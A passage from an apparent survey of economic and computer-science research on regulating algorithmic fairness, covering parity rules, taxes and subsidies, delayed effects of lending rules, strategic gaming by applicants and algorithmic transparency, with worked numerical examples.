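Coate and Loury asked whether a temporary rule could have permanent benefits. Hu and Chen's *A Short-term Intervention for Long-term Fairness in the Labor Market* (2018) describes a model in which it can. Under the rule, firms must hire entry-level workers from each group in proportion to its share of the population. For later jobs, they can hire freely based on each worker's record.

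The groups have the same natural abilities, but training costs more in a group with fewer successful members, perhaps because its members have fewer resources and contacts. If firms require the same training from everyone, they turn away able people from the disadvantaged group. Under the entry rule, they accept less training from that group, so they hire people of the same ability from both. Some of the new workers succeed, which makes training cheaper for the next generation in their group. The groups converge, and eventually firms would hire from both in equal proportions even without the rule.

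The entry rule avoids the patronizing outcome partly because firms can see how much training a worker has. They turn away anyone below the required level, even though that level is lower for the disadvantaged group. Workers also know that later employers will judge them on performance.

Hu and Chen compare the final outcome with the unequal outcomes that arise when firms ignore group membership or use it to predict ability. They prove that the final outcome is better for the disadvantaged group and no worse for the other group if demand for skilled workers is unsaturated, meaning that firms would hire more of them at the highest wage. If demand is limited, additional skilled workers can push down wages or take jobs that members of the other group would have had. The optimistic result also depends on their assumption that success spreads through a group by making training cheaper.

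### Whether selection helps the people selected

Being selected can help people, as when a job teaches them skills, or harm them, as when they default on a loan. Montaseri and Gohari (2024), in *Impact of Fairness Regulations on Institutions' Policies and Population Qualifications*, study how such effects change the long-run result of a fairness rule. In their model, an institution pays a penalty that grows with the gap between the groups' selection rates. The probability that a person's qualifications then rise or fall depends on their current level and on whether the institution selected them, but not on their group.

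Without a penalty, the gap in this model disappears over time as long as anyone can move from any level to any other. This leaves much less for a rule to achieve than in Coate and Loury's model, where the gap can last forever.

A penalty can even stop the gap in selection rates from closing. In one example, people are worth −2, −1 or +2 to the institution, and selecting someone at −1 makes them more likely to fall in value and less likely to rise. At the start, 60% of one group and 40% of the other are at +2. A weak penalty changes nothing, and the gap fades. A strong penalty keeps selection rates equal throughout. An intermediate penalty makes the institution select some people at −1 from the disadvantaged group, so more of that group fall and fewer rise. The gap ends up larger than it was at the start.

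Montaseri and Gohari also identify conditions that make equality the only possible steady state, whatever the penalty. One set is that people move at most one level at a time, and that being selected never makes them less likely to rise or more likely to fall. An apprenticeship probably meets these conditions better than a loan to someone who can't afford the repayments.

They tested the model on the grades of about 20,000 American law students, with invented probabilities of improvement and decline. In 100 random cases that met these conditions, the groups converged every time. In 20 other random cases that didn't meet them, a moderate penalty was applied, and in seven the gap was larger at the end than at the start. Because the probabilities are invented, these figures can't be used to estimate how often a real penalty would do harm. To estimate that, a regulator would need to compare the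 later grades or repayments of people whom a school or lender accepted because of the rule with those of similar people who were refused.

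## The view that regulators should change incentives, not models

Parity rules restrict the pattern of decisions a firm can make. Some researchers, most of them economists, would instead let the firm train the most accurate model it can, but would regulate what it discloses and what it gains from its decisions. This view has some support in computer science. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, argues that an algorithm's statistical properties are only loosely connected to what happens to people, so critics should look at the organisation that uses it.

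### Why a planner who cares about equity trains the same model

Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues (2020), in *An Economic Approach to Regulating Algorithms*, start with a social planner, an imaginary decision-maker who wants the best result for society. She has a limited number of places to fill, such as jobs or loans, and must predict who will do well. Welfare here is the total outcome of the people she selects, for example their output at work, and she may give more weight to the outcomes of a protected group. She selects a person if

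weight of the person's group × predicted outcome > cut-off

The cut-off depends on how many places there are. If the cut-off is 60, someone in a group with a weight of 1 needs a predicted outcome above 60, and someone in a group with a weight of 1.25 needs one above 48.

The planner's concern for equity therefore changes the thresholds but not the predictions. Suppose a college has one place left for the protected group and two applicants, one with a 70% chance of graduating and one with a 30% chance. If the college deletes the fact that distinguishes them, both appear to have a 50% chance and it has to choose at random, which lowers the expected chance that the admitted student graduates from 70% to 50%. The more weight the planner gives the group, the larger this loss, so the planner wants the model to use every useful fact, including group membership.

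She also uses biased data. If managers rate women half a point too low in performance reviews, she trains the model on the reviews and adds half a point to its predictions for women. She ignores the reviews only if she believes they contain no information about productivity. But she can't determine the size of the bias from the reviews alone, so the accuracy of her correction depends on how accurate her beliefs about the bias are.

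### What disclosure adds when a firm may be prejudiced

In practice, private firms build most of these models, and some of those firms may be prejudiced. Rambachan and colleagues represent a prejudiced firm as one that counts a protected worker's output at less than its true value. The regulator doesn't know which employers do this, or which facts about applicants predict output at each firm. It can control only which facts employers may use.

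Banning the use of group membership isn't enough to prevent discrimination. In an invented example, a prejudiced employer counts protected workers' output at half its value. Applicants with a certificate produce more. Where applicants live makes no difference to their output, but most protected applicants live in the south of the city, so the employer can still discriminate against them by using applicants' addresses.

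| Applicants | Share who are protected | Output per worker | Average value to the prejudiced employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certificate, north | 20% | $50,000 | $45,000 |
| No certificate, north | 30% | $40,000 | $34,000 |
| Certificate, south | 80% | $50,000 | $30,000 |
| No certificate, south | 90% | $40,000 | $22,000 |

A prejudiced employer that is allowed to use addresses prefers northerners without a certificate to southerners with one. If the regulator allows it to use only the certificate, and half of the applicants with a certificate and half of those without one live in the south, certificate holders are worth $37,500 on average to the employer and the others $28,000. It therefore hires certificate holders first, as an unprejudiced employer would.

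The regulator could ban all firms from using applicants' addresses, but a courier firm may have a good reason to use them if local applicants know the streets better. Allowing more facts improves honest firms' predictions but gives prejudiced firms more ways to screen people out, which Rambachan and colleagues call the flexibility trade-off. When humans decide without algorithms, even the best rules leave some discrimination if prejudice is strong enough to change whom some employers prefer.

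Algorithms can remove the trade-off if the regulator can audit them fully, seeing the data, the training procedure and the rule that turns predictions into decisions. The regulator can then check whether addresses predict output at a particular firm. The best regulation in the model lets each firm use any fact that predicts the outcome but bans the use of group membership. Discrimination then falls to zero, in the sense that prejudiced firms select the same people as unprejudiced ones. Disclosing only the decision rule does not help, because the regulator would learn that a firm uses addresses but not whether it has a good reason to.

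The planner gives the groups different thresholds, while the regulator forbids firms to consider group membership. They differ because Rambachan and colleagues assume that the regulator only wants to stop prejudice and gives both groups equal weight. If fewer protected applicants have the certificate, the protected group still gets fewer jobs, and the regulation isn't meant to narrow that gap.

### What the argument assumes about data and disclosure

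Rambachan and colleagues assume that the training data are a random sample of the population. Lenders' data usually aren't, because a lender sees repayments only from people it approved. If loan officers used to refuse creditworthy applicants from protected groups, the data won't show that those refusals were mistakes.

The regulator and the firm must also agree on the outcome to predict. Rambachan and colleagues cite a health-care algorithm that produced large racial disparities because it predicted the cost of patients' care instead of their health. An audit could confirm that such a model predicts costs accurately, but not whether costs are the right outcome to predict.

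The argument also depends on two assumptions about the groups. The first is that group membership adds nothing to the prediction once a firm knows all the relevant facts about an applicant. The second is that the facts that go with higher output are less common in the protected group. Suppose instead that a job rewards fluency in Spanish, and that 90% of fluent applicants are protected but only 20% of the others are. With the same outputs and prejudice as before, fluent applicants are worth $27,500 to the employer and the others $36,000. The employer would turn away the better workers even though it used only a relevant fact. A regulator could prevent this by ordering firms to hire in order of predicted output, but the regulator in the model lacks that power.

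The result also assumes that firms comply in good faith and that the audit reveals the true relationship between facts and outcomes. A real auditor would have only an estimate from limited data. Full disclosure is a lot to ask of a firm, which is one reason other researchers study audits that require only targeted explanations.

### Gans's case against fairness constraints

Gans (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness*, builds on this work to compare two approaches to regulation. In what he calls the computer science approach, the regulator makes firms train algorithms under a fairness constraint, such as demographic parity. In the economic approach, the algorithm predicts as accurately as possible and the decision-maker uses group thresholds to pursue equity. He compares fairness constraints to price controls, which he considers generally worse than targeted subsidies for helping particular people.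 He wants regulators to require transparency about how firms make decisions, audit gaps in outcomes and issue guidance on group thresholds.

His claim about welfare uses the planner's problem described above, with a weight for each group and a limited number of places. A planner with accurate predictions can reproduce the decisions of any constrained algorithm and may be able to improve on them, so the economic approach is never worse than constraining the algorithm, by the planner's own measure.

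Gans illustrates this with a health system that has limited resources to prevent diabetes, which is more common in some groups than in others. Part of the gap between the groups' average risk scores may come from poor data or methods, which the health system can improve. The rest is a real difference in risk. If a rule requires the system to select the same share of each group, the system treats some low-risk patients in one group and misses high-risk patients in another. Accurate scores would let it find the patients at highest risk in every group and then decide openly how much priority to give each group.

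How much a constraint worsens predictions depends on the data, as Gans explains using work by the economist Annie Liang and colleagues. Suppose a hospital has better records for rich patients, and the lowest error rates it can achieve are 10% for rich patients and 20% for poor ones. It can equalise them only by making predictions worse for rich patients, which is levelling down. Another hospital has one algorithm with error rates of 10% for rich patients and 20% for poor ones, a second with the reverse, and a third with 14% for both. If no algorithm has lower error rates than the third for both groups, requiring equal error rates doesn't make the hospital give up an algorithm that is better for both.

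The two approaches are closer than Gans suggests. A firm can satisfy equal opportunity by changing its thresholds without changing its model, as Hardt and colleagues proposed. Gans's proof also compares choices made by a planner who maximises welfare, whereas a bank that is free to choose its thresholds will choose the most profitable ones. Someone has to make the bank choose others. In Fu and colleagues' model, lowering the protected group's relative threshold leads the lender to spend less on accuracy. Gans avoids this problem by assuming that prediction quality is fixed.

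He also offers little evidence. He reports that algorithms with group thresholds are 5% to 30% more accurate than constrained ones, but cites no studies for that range. He also argues that his approach fits existing anti-discrimination law better. But the law is an obstacle in American hiring, at least, because *Title 42* of the U.S. Code makes it unlawful to "use different cutoff scores" by race or sex for employment-related tests.

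### Taxes and subsidies that enforce a fairness target

A regulator can also influence a profit-maximising firm by changing the prices it faces. Peysakhovich, Kroer and Usunier (2022), in *Implementing Fairness Constraints in Markets Using Taxes and Subsidies*, study markets such as online advertising, where advertisers with limited budgets compete for ad slots and prices adjust until demand matches supply. They prove that taxes and subsidies can make such a market meet any achievable target that can be written as a linear constraint, such as "this employer's ads must appear equally often to men and women".

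The tax on each purchase is

tax = shadow price of the constraint × how much the purchase counts towards it

The shadow price measures how much the constraint restricts the market. For the employer's ads, a slot seen by a man counts as +1 and a slot seen by a woman as −1. An employer that would otherwise advertise mainly to men therefore pays a tax on men's slots and receives an equal subsidy on women's slots.

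The market's designer, for example the advertising platform, doesn't need to know what the slots are worth to advertisers. It can find the right tax by trial and error:

new tax = old tax + step size × remaining gap

Suppose the employer shows 70 ads to men and 30 to women, a gap of 40. With a step size of 0.1 cents, the tax starts at 4 cents. If the gap then shrinks to 10, the tax rises by 1 cent to 5 cents, and it keeps rising until the gap closes. This method worked quickly in small simulated markets.

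A market can meet the target and still leave people worse off. In one of Peysakhovich and colleagues' examples, retold here with job ads, two employers and two shops each have $1 to spend on men's and women's ad slots. One employer values all the men's slots at $1.50 and all the women's at $0.40, and the other has the reverse values. Each shop values all the slots of one kind at $5 and all those of the other at $2. Without a rule, all the slots of each kind cost $1.50. Each employer buys a third of the kind it prefers, and the shops buy the rest.

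A rule then requires each employer to advertise equally to men and women. All the slots together are worth $1.90 to an employer, but they cost at least $2, because each shop will spend its whole dollar on its favourite kind of slot. The tax and subsidy don't change this, because they cancel out when an employer buys both kinds equally. Both employers stop advertising, so nobody sees a job ad, and the shops get all the slots for a third less.

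A subsidy can even hurt someone who is entitled to it. In a second example, job seekers pay to appear in front of recruiters, and everyone prefers the same recruiter. The designer subsidises a disadvantaged group's access to that recruiter. This pushes other job seekers towards the less popular one, where the price rises from $1.33 to $1.50. One member of the subsidised group, who had been relying on the less popular recruiter, ends up worse off.

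Peysakhovich and colleagues then simulated 100 random markets for each type of rule, and the protected group's total exposure never fell the way it had in the job-ad example. They point out that buyers in these markets almost always spent their whole budgets, which makes it unlikely that anyone would leave. Parity rules still helped some members of the intended group and hurt others. A subsidy that guaranteed a minimum level of exposure did better and hurt few members of that group. The taxes are designed to make the market meet the constraint, so they can't fix a badly chosen one.

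The closest real case is Meta's advertising system. To settle a case about discriminatory housing ads, Meta agreed with the US Department of Justice in 2022 to bring the audience of each ad closer to the mix of people eligible to see it. Its system raises or lowers the advertiser's bid for particular users, which works much like a subsidy or a tax. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reports on 36 pairs of identical ads run with and without the system. In all 18 tests on race, the gap was above 10% without the system and below 10% with it. But across the pairs, the ads reached 9.8% fewer people on average with the system, and the cost of reaching 1,000 people rose by 12%. In four of six tests with an ad for a hair product, both groups saw the ad less.

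These ads had budgets of $20 and ran for a day, so results may differ for larger campaigns. Imana and colleagues also tried splitting an advertiser's budget between the groups. This cost less than Meta's system and reached more people in every group, so the harm came at least partly from how Meta chose to comply.

### A fairness tax in a simulated market

A regulator could also tax unfairness without requiring a particular result. Thibodeau, Nekoei and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Balancing Profit and Fairness in Risk-Based Pricing Markets*, using a simulation they built called MarketSim. It has three income groups and either two health insurers or five lenders. Each firm sets a price for each group, and poorer consumers cost more to serve. Consumers choose a firm or opt out, and higher prices make them more likely to opt out.

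The regulator aims to shrink the gap between income groups in the share of people who opt out. No single firm controls that gap, so the regulator taxes each firm's profit according to the difference between groups in the chance of buying from that firm. Thibodeau and colleagues prove that if this difference is at most ε for each of n firms, the gap in opt-outs is at most n × ε. This guarantee is loose when there are many firms. For example, five lenders that each have a difference of 5 percentage points could still produce a 25-point gap in opt-outs.

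The simulated regulator sets a tax rate for each of 20 fairness brackets. It learns the rates by trial and error to try to maximise a welfare score, which is the firms' average after-tax profit multiplied by the market's fairness. A penalty discourages rates far from a simple schedule in which less fair firms pay more. In the table, fairness has a maximum of 1, and profit is shown as a share of what the firms would earn if they colluded.

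| Market | Policy | Fairness | Profit | Consumers who opt out | Welfare score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance | No tax | 0.82 | 0.70 | 13.7% | 0.57 |
| Insurance | Simple tax | 0.90 | 0.64 | 12.0% | 0.58 |
| Insurance | Learned tax | 0.90 | 0.71 | 12.1% | 0.63 |
| Insurance | No tax, firms collude | 0.85 | 1.00 | 33.5% | 0.85 |
| Credit | No tax | 0.66 | 0.63 | 17.3% | 0.42 |
| Credit | Simple tax | 0.71 | 0.55 | 15.9% | 0.39 |
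| Credit | Learned tax | 0.77 | 0.62 | 21.8% | 0.48 |
| Credit | No tax, firms collude | 0.71 | 1.00 | 39.5% | 0.71 |

In insurance, the learned tax raises both fairness and profit, and fewer people go without cover. In credit, fairness rises by 16%, but so does the share of people who go without a loan. Fewer low-income consumers opt out, while more middle- and high-income consumers do.

The welfare score leaves out consumers' utility, so it can't show whether that exchange is worthwhile. It ranks collusion first in both markets, even though collusion drives away a third or more of consumers. Thibodeau and colleagues acknowledge that their fairness measure can give a market a better score for excluding everyone more equally, and suggest measuring how much consumers gain instead. They also think the learned tax may keep profits high by acting as an "implicit coordination device" between firms,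 which would worry a competition authority.

The results depend on the values the researchers chose for each group's price sensitivity and cost to serve. In the simulation, firms can respond to the tax only by changing prices. A real insurer might also redesign its policies, stop advertising to some customers or leave the market, and the simulation can't show how often that would happen.

### Incentives also need measurements and forecasts

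A regulator who taxes unfairness has to measure it, which raises the same questions as choosing a parity rule. *Fairness Incentives in Response to Unfair Dynamic Pricing* (2024) proposes a similar tax, and the regulator would spend part of the revenue on subsidies for the under-represented group. The paper assumes that the regulator can calculate each firm's fairness from who buys its product. But Meta, for example, doesn't know its users' race, so it estimates race from surnames and zip codes.

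Firms have less incentive to make ad delivery fair when a rule measures fairness poorly. Meta's settlement counts how often an ad appears, not how many people see it, so Imana and colleagues point out that an ad shown once each to 100 men and 100 times to one woman would count as perfectly equal. The settlement also requires only a certain share of ads to meet the target, whatever their size. For race, Meta may leave out 19% of the larger housing ads. If these were the biggest campaigns and housing ads varied in size as much as political ads do, the exemption would cover 79% of all ad views.

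Regulators cannot enforce some targets through incentives alone. In *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026) consider a regulator who charges AI firms an entry fee and lets them earn it back only if their models do well on tests. They prove that the scheme can keep out every firm that breaks the rules and keep every firm that follows them only if every random mixture of failing models also fails. Rules with several criteria often don't meet this condition. Suppose a model must be at least 80% accurate for men and for women. A firm has one model that is 95% accurate for men and 70% for women, and another with the opposite scores. Both fail, but if the firm picks one at random for each customer, it reaches 82.5% accuracy for both sexes and passes without improving either model.

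Changing incentives can also replace one inequality with another. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) examines fairness tests that normally conflict, such as equal error rates and equally reliable predictions for each group. A designer can satisfy these tests together by adjusting the consequences of a decision, because people change their behaviour in response. But the same decision may then have different consequences for each group, such as a larger fine for one.

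Trial and error reduces the need to forecast responses. Peysakhovich and colleagues' method finds the right tax without knowing anyone's preferences, as long as those preferences and budgets stay the same while it learns. But it checks only whether the market has met the target. In the example with the two employers, the gap is zero once both have stopped advertising, so the designer would have no reason to change the tax.

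## Do regulators know what people value and how they will respond?

A regulator who sets any fairness target assumes something about what is good for people. Requiring equal approval rates, for example, treats every loan as equally good for whoever gets it. If that is wrong, a bank can meet the target and still leave the protected group worse off. The regulator may also be wrong about behaviour, for instance by expecting applicants to behave as before when a threshold changes.

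### When an extra loan makes the borrower worse off

Suppose a loan is worth +1 to a borrower who repays it and −2 to one who defaults. The loan then benefits a borrower on average only if she is more than two-thirds likely to repay.

A hypothetical bank approves 60 of its 100 regular applicants and 50 of its 100 protected ones, and 90% of the borrowers in each group repay. If a group's welfare is its number of repayments minus twice its number of defaults, the regular group's welfare is 42 and the protected group's is 35. A law then requires equal approval rates. The regular borrowers are too profitable to turn away, so the bank approves ten more protected applicants. Five of them repay, which adds 5 to the protected group's welfare, and five default, which subtracts 10, so the group's welfare falls to 30. Equalizing the approval rates has widened the welfare gap between the groups from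 7 to 12.

### Equalising the wrong measure

A rule can also harm the protected group when every loan is good for the borrower. Ben-Porat, Sandomirskiy and Tennenholtz (2019), in *Protecting the Protected Group*, treat each parity rule as an attempt to equalise welfare under some assumed utility. Demographic parity fits the assumption that every loan is worth the same, while equal opportunity fits the assumption that a loan is worth something only to people who repay.

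In the main example, every loan is in fact worth the same to whoever gets it, but the regulator imposes equal opportunity. This version uses 300 people in each group and adds dollar amounts. The bank earns $1,000 on a repaid loan and loses $2,000 on a default, so it lends to anyone who is more than two-thirds likely to repay.

| | Chance of repaying | Loans before the rule | Loans after the rule |
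|---|---|---|---|
| Regular group | 200 people at 75%, 100 at 25% | 200 | 200 |
| Protected group | 100 people at 100%, 200 at 0% | 100 | 86 |

Before the rule, the protected group gets half as many loans as the regular group. But the bank approves all of the protected group's good applicants and only 86% of the regular group's (150 out of 175), so the protected group does better by the regulator's measure. The bank could close this gap by lending to the 100 riskiest regular applicants, at a cost of $125,000. Instead, it refuses 14 protected applicants who were certain to repay, because that costs only $14,000.

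Ben-Porat and colleagues prove that this can't happen if the assumed and true utilities agree on which group is worse off. The bank's profit from each group is highest at the level of lending it chose freely, and falls as lending moves away from that level. So when a rule forces the groups together, the bank settles somewhere between the two starting points. Lending to the group that the regulator counts as worse off rises, and everyone in it who used to get a loan still gets one.

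So a regulator only needs to measure utility well enough to rank the groups. For example, if its estimates are never wrong by more than a factor of 1.2, it can be sure of the ranking when one group's estimated welfare is more than 1.44 times (1.2 squared) the other's. In the example above, counting loans would have ranked the groups correctly.

The proof assumes that, on average, a loan doesn't leave any type of applicant worse off. Ben-Porat and colleagues argue that nobody would rationally apply otherwise, but people often apply without knowing their chances of repaying that well. The paper adds that its results hold without the assumption, but the case of the ten extra loans suggests that this result doesn't. In that case, the protected group is behind in both approvals and true welfare, yet the rule makes it worse off because the new borrowers are only 50% likely to repay.

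### Loans that damage later credit scores

The best-known warning about such loans is *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018), which measured a group's welfare by the average change in its members' credit scores after one round of lending. Repayment raises a borrower's score, default lowers it, and a refusal leaves it unchanged. The survey *Performative Prediction* (2023) names Coate and Loury's model of training as a forerunner of this kind of work.

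In an invented example, a repayment adds 75 points and a default takes away 150. The protected group's chances of repaying are spread evenly from 20% to 100%, and the bank lends to the safest applicants first.

| Share of the protected group approved | Average change in the group's credit score |
|---|---|
| 31% (the bank's own choice if it needs a 75% chance of repayment) | +14.6 |
| 42% | +15.6 |
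| 60% | +12.6 |
| 90% | −5.4 |

Liu and colleagues call this relationship the outcome curve. It rises as long as the next borrower is likely enough to repay, and then falls. A rule that makes the bank lend to 42% of the group instead of 31% helps the group. At 60%, the group still gains from lending, but less than it would without a rule. At 90%, lending lowers the group's average score.

Demographic parity and equal opportunity can each put the bank anywhere on this curve. As in Coate and Loury's model, both are most likely to overshoot when the protected group is small. Equal opportunity often raises lending to the protected group less, since it counts only people who repay. It can even reduce lending to that group if the bank already approves a larger share of the group's good applicants. This happened to the 14 reliable borrowers in Ben-Porat and colleagues' example.

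In this model, a bank that only maximises profit never lowers the group's average score. This follows from the assumption that the bank loses more from a default, relative to what it gains from repayment, than the borrower does. This is reasonable for an ordinary loan, where the bank risks the whole sum to earn some interest. It might not hold for a lender that earns high fees from people who fall behind.

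The case for a fairness rule is stronger if the bank underestimates the protected group's ability to repay. Such a bank lends the group too little without the rule, so the rule can increase lending by more before it harms anyone.

Liu and colleagues suggest dropping the comparison between groups and having the bank choose the level of lending that most raises the protected group's average score, subject to a limit on how much profit it gives up. In the example, the bank would approve 42%, which would cost it about $1,700 per 100 applicants if it earns $1,000 on a repaid loan and loses $3,000 on a default. To do this, the bank or its regulator has to predict how a loan affects a borrower, which is harder than predicting whether she repays.

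### What happens when the borrowers come back

Liu and colleagues looked at borrowers' scores after lending, but not at what the lender would earn from lending to them again. In *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) have the same people return to the lender with their new scores. Lending to someone just below the usual threshold costs the lender almost nothing on average, and if she repays, she returns as a safer customer. Lending a little more now can therefore make the lender better off later.

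They simulated this with 500,000 applicants drawn from American credit-score data. The lender gained 1 on a repaid loan and lost 5 on a default, and fairness meant lowering the refusal rate of whichever group the lender refused most. The lender's most profitable threshold for Black applicants was initially about 655. But with the same 75-point gains and 150-point losses as above, for any threshold between 655 and about 580, some more generous policy did better once people returned and left neither side worse off. When repayment added 150 points instead of 75, this was true down to about 550.

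The effect of a fairness rule depends heavily on how the lender complies. When fairness meant narrowing the gap in refusal rates, the lender also raised the threshold for white applicants, who made up 88% of the population. It lost more on them than it gained on Black applicants, and it did best by ignoring fairness.

A lower refusal rate also doesn't show that borrowers' scores have risen. With these point values, a loan raises a borrower's score on average only if she is more than two-thirds likely to repay, the same break-even point as in the +1 and −2 example. Valdrighi and colleagues tested an extreme case in which repayment added nothing to a borrower's score and default still lowered it by 150 points. Lending more to Black applicants made them less creditworthy but improved the lender's accuracy, because those who defaulted became easier to classify correctly as bad risks. A regulator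 who judged the policy by refusal rates and accuracy would have seen both improve.

### Improving and gaming

So far, people's scores have changed only because of what happened to their loans, but people can also change their scores on purpose. Someone who pays her bills on time for a year becomes a better borrower. Someone who pays to be listed on a stranger's well-kept credit account gets a higher score but is no more likely to repay. Researchers call the first "improvement" and the second "gaming" or "manipulation".

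*Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (Alhanouti and Naghizadeh, 2025) models people who can either game an algorithm or improve themselves. Gaming is easier, but improvement usually raises the score more. When improvement is not too hard, people just below the threshold tend to game, because a small boost is enough to pass. People further down improve, and people far below do nothing.

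Suppose that gaming adds 25 points to a person's score and improvement adds 60. Seventy members of a disadvantaged group currently couldn't repay a loan: 20 with a score of 605, 40 with 580 and 10 with 550. At a threshold of 620, the people at 605 game their scores and the people at 580 improve. If a fairness rule leads the lender to lower the threshold to 600, the people at 605 get loans without doing anything, and the people at 580 switch from improving to gaming.

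| Threshold | Approvals the lender expects if it ignores responses | Actual approvals | Approved after gaming | Approved after improving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 20 | 70 | 40 | 10 |
| 620 | 0 | 60 | 20 | 40 |
| 635 | 0 | 60 | 0 | 60 |

Lowering the threshold from 620 to 600 adds only ten approvals and cuts the number of these borrowers who can repay from 40 to 10. Whether a lower threshold leads more or fewer people to improve depends on where they start, as with training in Coate and Loury's model. If most of the group had scored 550, the lower threshold would have brought a loan within reach and led more of them to improve.

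Alhanouti and Naghizadeh prove, under fairly strict conditions, that if a parity rule lowers the disadvantaged group's threshold and raises the advantaged group's, unqualified members of the disadvantaged group game the algorithm more and that group's members improve less, while the advantaged group improves more.

In the example, a lender that anticipates these responses can choose a threshold of 635, which borrowers can reach by improving but not by gaming, so all 60 borrowers can repay. Alhanouti and Naghizadeh prove that, under their conditions, such a lender sets higher thresholds than one that ignores responses. It also needs a smaller change to comply with a fairness rule, because it measures the gap after people have responded, when improvement has already closed part of it. A lender that ignores responses measures the gap on old data, and its decisions may become unequal again once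 people respond.

A simulation using credit-score data for white and Black Americans compared a lender that ignored how people would respond with one that anticipated their responses. At the start, 76% of the white group and 34% of the Black group were qualified. Under demographic parity, the lender that ignored responses cut the threshold for Black applicants sharply, and fewer of them ended up qualified than with no fairness rule. The lender that anticipated responses lowered the threshold only modestly and largely avoided this harm. In theory, it didn't avoid the harm entirely, because any cut in the threshold can weaken the incentive to improve.

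These effects are probably smaller in practice than in the simulation. Alhanouti and Naghizadeh cite estimates that improvement adds about 45 to 85 points to a credit score, which is 8% to 15% of the scale from 300 to 850. In the simulation, improvement moves people by 45% to 85% of the whole scale.

Higher thresholds also cost applicants money. Some people who would repay have low scores and must now spend money on gaming to get a loan. The people at 580 in the example get a loan whether the threshold is 600 or 620, but they spend less on gaming at 600. The people in the model care only about being approved, so they prefer the lower threshold. Whether it is better for them depends on how much a default would later hurt them, which a regulator must know to judge their utility.

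### Publishing the algorithm to people who will use it

People can game an algorithm more easily if they know how it works. Fair Isaac, the company behind the FICO credit score, keeps its exact formula secret partly for this reason. *Price of Transparency in Strategic Machine Learning* (Akyol, Langbort and Başar, 2016) assumes that transparency harms the algorithm's designer. It measures the harm by dividing the designer's losses when users know the algorithm by the designer's losses when they don't.

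*Algorithmic Transparency With Strategic Users* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2020) shows that a firm can gain by publishing its algorithm. The firm in the paper's model wants to hire talented people but can't observe talent, so its algorithm uses two facts about each applicant. One is causal, such as education, which makes people more productive and is easier for talented people to acquire. The other is only correlated with talent, and anyone can fake it with almost no effort once they know what it is.

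While the algorithm is secret, talented people can rely partly on the correlate to set them apart, so they invest little in education. Once the firm publishes it, everyone fakes the correlate, which stops being useful. Talented people then have to study more to stand out, and the firm may gain more from their extra education than it loses in predictive power.

In a simplified example with invented numbers, a firm has 100 talented applicants and 100 others, and the job is worth $6,000 to each of them. The firm's secret algorithm picks people with a certain hobby, which 70 of the talented applicants and 30 of the others have. Once the algorithm is published, everyone lists the hobby, so the firm instead hires people who complete a training course.

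| | Secret algorithm | Published, course costs $4,500 for the talented and $7,000 for others | Published, course costs $2,000 for the talented and $2,500 for others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talented people hired | 70 | 100 | 100 |
| Others hired | 30 | 0 | 100 |
| Applicants' total gain, after course costs | $600,000 | $150,000 | $750,000 |

In the middle column, only talented people find the course worthwhile. The firm gets exactly the workers it wants, but applicants as a whole lose because the course uses up most of what the job is worth to them. In the last column, the course demands little enough that everyone finds it worthwhile. The firm can no longer tell who is talented, but it still gains if the course raises productivity enough, and applicants gain too.

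Wang and colleagues find that such shared gains are the exception. Whether the firm prefers publication or secrecy, applicants usually prefer the opposite. A law that requires disclosure would therefore mostly affect firms whose applicants stand to gain, since it changes nothing for firms that would have published anyway. A firm that publishes voluntarily deserves more suspicion, because its applicants would usually have preferred secrecy.

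Firms may also misjudge their own interests. A firm that relies heavily on a correlate has the most obvious reason to keep its algorithm secret. But the better the correlate works, the less reason talented applicants have to study, so this firm may have the most to gain from publishing. If the course is moderately priced for talented applicants and costs others only slightly more, a firm that publishes hires both groups, so publishing is more attractive when most applicants are talented.

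These results depend on the firm being able to tell which facts are causal, or at least to retrain its algorithm until only the causal ones still predict well. They also concern publishing the whole algorithm. Explaining a single decision reveals less and can attract customers.

### Equal tests, unequal stakes

Adjusting the consequences of a decision can reconcile conflicting fairness tests, but it doesn't always mean treating groups differently. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, published in April 2026, works out when it does. It considers four conditions:

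- *Error-rate balance*: another name for equalized odds, applied here to people who do and don't comply with a requirement.
- *Predictive parity*: a favourable decision is equally likely to be correct in both groups.
- *Aligned incentives*: the algorithm never makes people in either group less likely to comply than they would be without any incentive.
- *Equal stakes*: the same decision has the same consequences in both groups.

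Take a tax authority that decides whom to audit. A person complies by filing an honest return, and the favourable decision is no audit. The stakes are what an audit costs her. She files honestly if

cost of honesty ≤ stakes × [P(no audit | honest) − P(no audit | dishonest)]

Suppose that in both groups, X and Y, 80% of honest people and 30% of dishonest people escape an audit, which satisfies error-rate balance. Honesty costs people an average of $0 in group X and $1,000 in group Y, with a standard deviation of $1,000 in both. Some people have a negative cost because they would rather be honest anyway.

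| Cost of an audit in X and in Y | Honest people in X and in Y | Unaudited people who are honest in X and in Y |
|---|---|---|
| $2,000 and $2,000 | 84% and 50% | 93% and 73% |
| $2,000 and $4,000 | 84% and 84% | 93% and 93% |

With equal stakes, fewer people in Y are honest, so escaping an audit is weaker evidence of honesty in that group and predictive parity fails. Doubling the stakes for Y makes the groups behave alike, and the first three conditions then all hold. The paper proves that a designer can always achieve this. The designer first equalises the error rates by making decisions partly random, then adjusts the stakes until both groups comply at the same rate.

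When one group has higher costs throughout, as Y does here, fewer of its members will comply at any common level of stakes, so equal compliance requires unequal stakes. If neither group's costs are higher throughout, both groups will comply equally at some common level, but that level may not be a good one. In one of the paper's examples, 50% of one group and 16% of the other would comply without incentives, and strong equal stakes raise both to 84%. In another, the starting rates are 50% and 84%, and the only equal stakes that equalize the rates punish compliance and lower both to 16%. This levelling down breaks the third condition.

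The paper presents this as a proof of what is possible but doesn't recommend it. It notes that income-scaled penalties and means-tested benefits already attach different consequences to the same decision. But those depend on income, and a penalty that depended on race or sex would be much harder to defend in court.

A regulator would also need to know how much compliance costs the members of each group, which is private information. If honesty cost people in Y $500 on average instead of $1,000, an audit cost of $3,000 would be enough to match X's rate of honesty. At $4,000, 93% of Y would be honest compared with 84% of X, so predictive parity would fail in the other direction, and members of Y would face a heavier penalty than parity required.

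## Do mandated explanations help consumers?

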